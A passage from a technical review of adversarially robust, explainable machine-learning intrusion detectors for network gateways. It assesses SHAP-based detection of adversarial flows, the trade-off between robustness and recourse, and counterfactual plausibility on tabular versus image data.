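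Sharma and colleagues also give no separate false-alarm rate for benign flows. The gateway would have to check benign-looking flows as well, because a successful attack makes a flow look benign. But according to the method's formulas, the autoencoder learns only from the fingerprints of malicious flows, and benign flows might have quite different fingerprints.

It is also easy to create impossible inputs with tabular data. The dataset includes the smallest, largest and average packet size of each flow, and an attack that changes every number independently could raise the smallest above the largest. Such rows may be easier to detect than any traffic an attacker could really send.

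### An attacker who knows about the fingerprints

Sharma and colleagues assume that the attacker has full access to the classifier, but they did not test an attacker who also tries to keep the fingerprint normal. Such an attacker could add the autoencoder's reconstruction error to the attack's loss, as with the detector for ship pictures. SHAP values for neural networks come from a modified backward pass, so the attacker can at least approximate the gradients needed for this.

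DeepFool, which stops as soon as the classification flips, already escaped detection more often than the other two attacks, possibly because smaller changes leave more normal fingerprints. This is another reason to test an attacker who deliberately tries to produce normal fingerprints. Until someone runs that test, the near-perfect detection rates apply only to attackers who ignore the defence.

The method also requires the gateway to explain every flow, not only those that trigger an alert, because an altered flow that fools the classifier would not trigger one. Sharma and colleagues describe the method as fast enough for devices with few resources, but they ran it on a V100 server GPU and do not report how long each explanation takes.

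SHAP's method for neural networks compares each flow with a set of background flows. With 100 background flows, an explanation takes at least 100 forward and 100 backward passes, while classification takes one forward pass. A network with 39 inputs and two hidden layers of 64 units needs about 6,700 multiplications per pass, so explaining 100 flows per second would take roughly 133 million multiplications per second. A gateway processor that performs a billion multiplications per second would spend about 133 milliseconds of each second on explanations, slightly more than the budget in the earlier example. At the same traffic rate, a false-alarm rate of 0.45 per cent would add about 39,000 alarms a day. Adversarial training adds no computation per flow.

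### Robustness and recourse

People affected by a decision often want to know what they would have to change to get a different one. Researchers call this change recourse. An administrator might ask how much a harmless camera must reduce its connection rate to stop triggering alarms. An attacker could use the same answer to evade the detector.

In *On the Trade-offs between Adversarial Robustness and Actionable Explanations*, Krishna, Agarwal and Lakkaraju (2024) studied how adversarial training affects recourse, the changes suggested to a person to obtain a desired decision. They used logistic regression and small neural networks on credit risk, income and bail data. As the perturbation budget in training grew from 0 to 0.3, the suggested changes became larger (higher cost) and led to the desired decision less often (lower validity). Above a budget of 0.2, validity fell to zero on average.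 Making the networks deeper or wider did not help.

One feature is enough to show the mechanism. Suppose a bank scores applicants by their savings $x$, scaled from 0 to 1, with

$$f(x) = w\,(x - 0.5)$$

and approves a loan if the score is at least 1. With $w = 10$, an applicant with savings of 0.4 has a score of −1 and needs savings of 0.6, an increase of 0.2. An attacker who can shift $x$ by $\varepsilon$ changes the score by $\varepsilon w$, so adversarial training tends to make $w$ smaller. If it falls to 4, the applicant's score is −0.4 and the required savings rise to 0.75, an increase of 0.35. Validity can fall for the same reason. A search that tries increases of up to 0.3 finds a solution for the first model but not for the second.

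In this example, the increase depends on the bank's demand for a clear margin. If a score just above 0 were enough, both models would require an increase of 0.1. With many features, adversarial training can also move the decision boundary farther away. Etmann and colleagues defined robustness as the distance to the nearest input with a different answer. That distance is also the smallest change that would give an applicant recourse, so a model that resists small changes by an attacker must also resist the same changes by an honest applicant.

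The theorems of Krishna and colleagues limit how much the change needed for recourse can differ in size between the robust and non-robust models, but they don't prove that the robust model always requires a larger change. The evidence for that comes from their experiments, which did not include network traffic. For an intrusion detector, requiring larger changes is partly welcome because attackers also have to change more to evade detection. The disadvantage is that owners of legitimate devices that trigger false alarms would have to change more to avoid them.

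### Tables compared with images

On images, adversarial training often makes explanations easier to read. In the bachelor's thesis *Are Neural Networks Robust to Gradient-Based Adversaries Also More Explainable?*, Senthilkumar (2024) tested whether this also holds for tabular data. The thesis compared small networks trained on MNIST digits with even smaller ones trained on California Housing, a table with eight features per district. For each network, Senthilkumar generated counterfactuals, which are inputs changed until the network assigns them to another class, and measured their distance from real examples of that class. A shorter distance means a more plausible counterfactual.

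Senthilkumar stopped some searches just past the decision boundary and let others continue to the point the network scored as most typical of the new class. The table compares ordinary training with the strongest of three PGD settings.

| | MNIST, ordinary | MNIST, robust | Housing, ordinary | Housing, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 98.1% | 96.9% | 85.7% | 77.1% |
| Robust accuracy, PGD | 0.2% | 65.3% | 21.7% | 64.7% |
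| Distance just past the boundary | 0.437 | 0.412 | 1.673 | 1.196 |
| Distance at the most typical point | 0.390 | 0.221 | 2.358 | 2.762 |

Robust training made counterfactuals near the boundary more plausible on both datasets. At the most typical point, it greatly improved plausibility on the digits but reduced it on the housing data. Senthilkumar suggests that robust training moved the network's representation of a typical example away from the real data. The large loss of clean accuracy on the housing data fits this explanation.

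The comparison has confounding factors. The housing network had only ten hidden units, compared with 128 for the digits, and may have lacked the capacity to become robust without losing accuracy. The perturbation budget was 0.3 in both cases, but its severity depends on how the features are scaled. The distances were also measured differently, so they can be compared only within a dataset.

The housing results near the boundary are compatible with those of Krishna and colleagues, because a robust model may require a larger change and still lead to a more realistic example. An applicant would then get advice that is more believable but harder to follow.

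Cresswell (2025) argues in *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* that other kinds of data lack the match images show between robust features and patterns people perceive. The cited studies concern text and speech, so the claim is plausible but not established for tabular data. In network traffic, a robust feature might be a combination of packet timing and size that an attacker can hardly change but an administrator would not recognise. A robust model's attributions might still be sparser, because the argument of Chalasani and colleagues about weak inputs doesn't depend on the inputs being pixels.

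### Combining robustness and explanations in a detector

None of these measurements comes from a gateway. Tolay's times and stability results are for tree models tested with random noise but not under attack. Sharma and colleagues studied neural networks under attack, including an adversarially trained model, but for that model they tested only how well it detected altered flows, not its explanations. Tolay also cites a 2026 study by Munilla and Khammas that evaluated SHAP and LIME on neural network and random forest intrusion detectors under DeepFool attacks.

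Results don't transfer easily between neural networks and decision trees. A decision tree's output changes in steps, so it has no useful gradient and PGD can't be used directly to attack or train it. An attacker can still query the tree repeatedly, or make adversarial flows on a neural network and try them on the tree. A manufacturer that chooses XGBoost for its fast explanations therefore needs a different method of robust training. It then has to check whether the explanations are still stable and fast, since robust training may change the depth of the trees and thus how long TreeSHAP takes.
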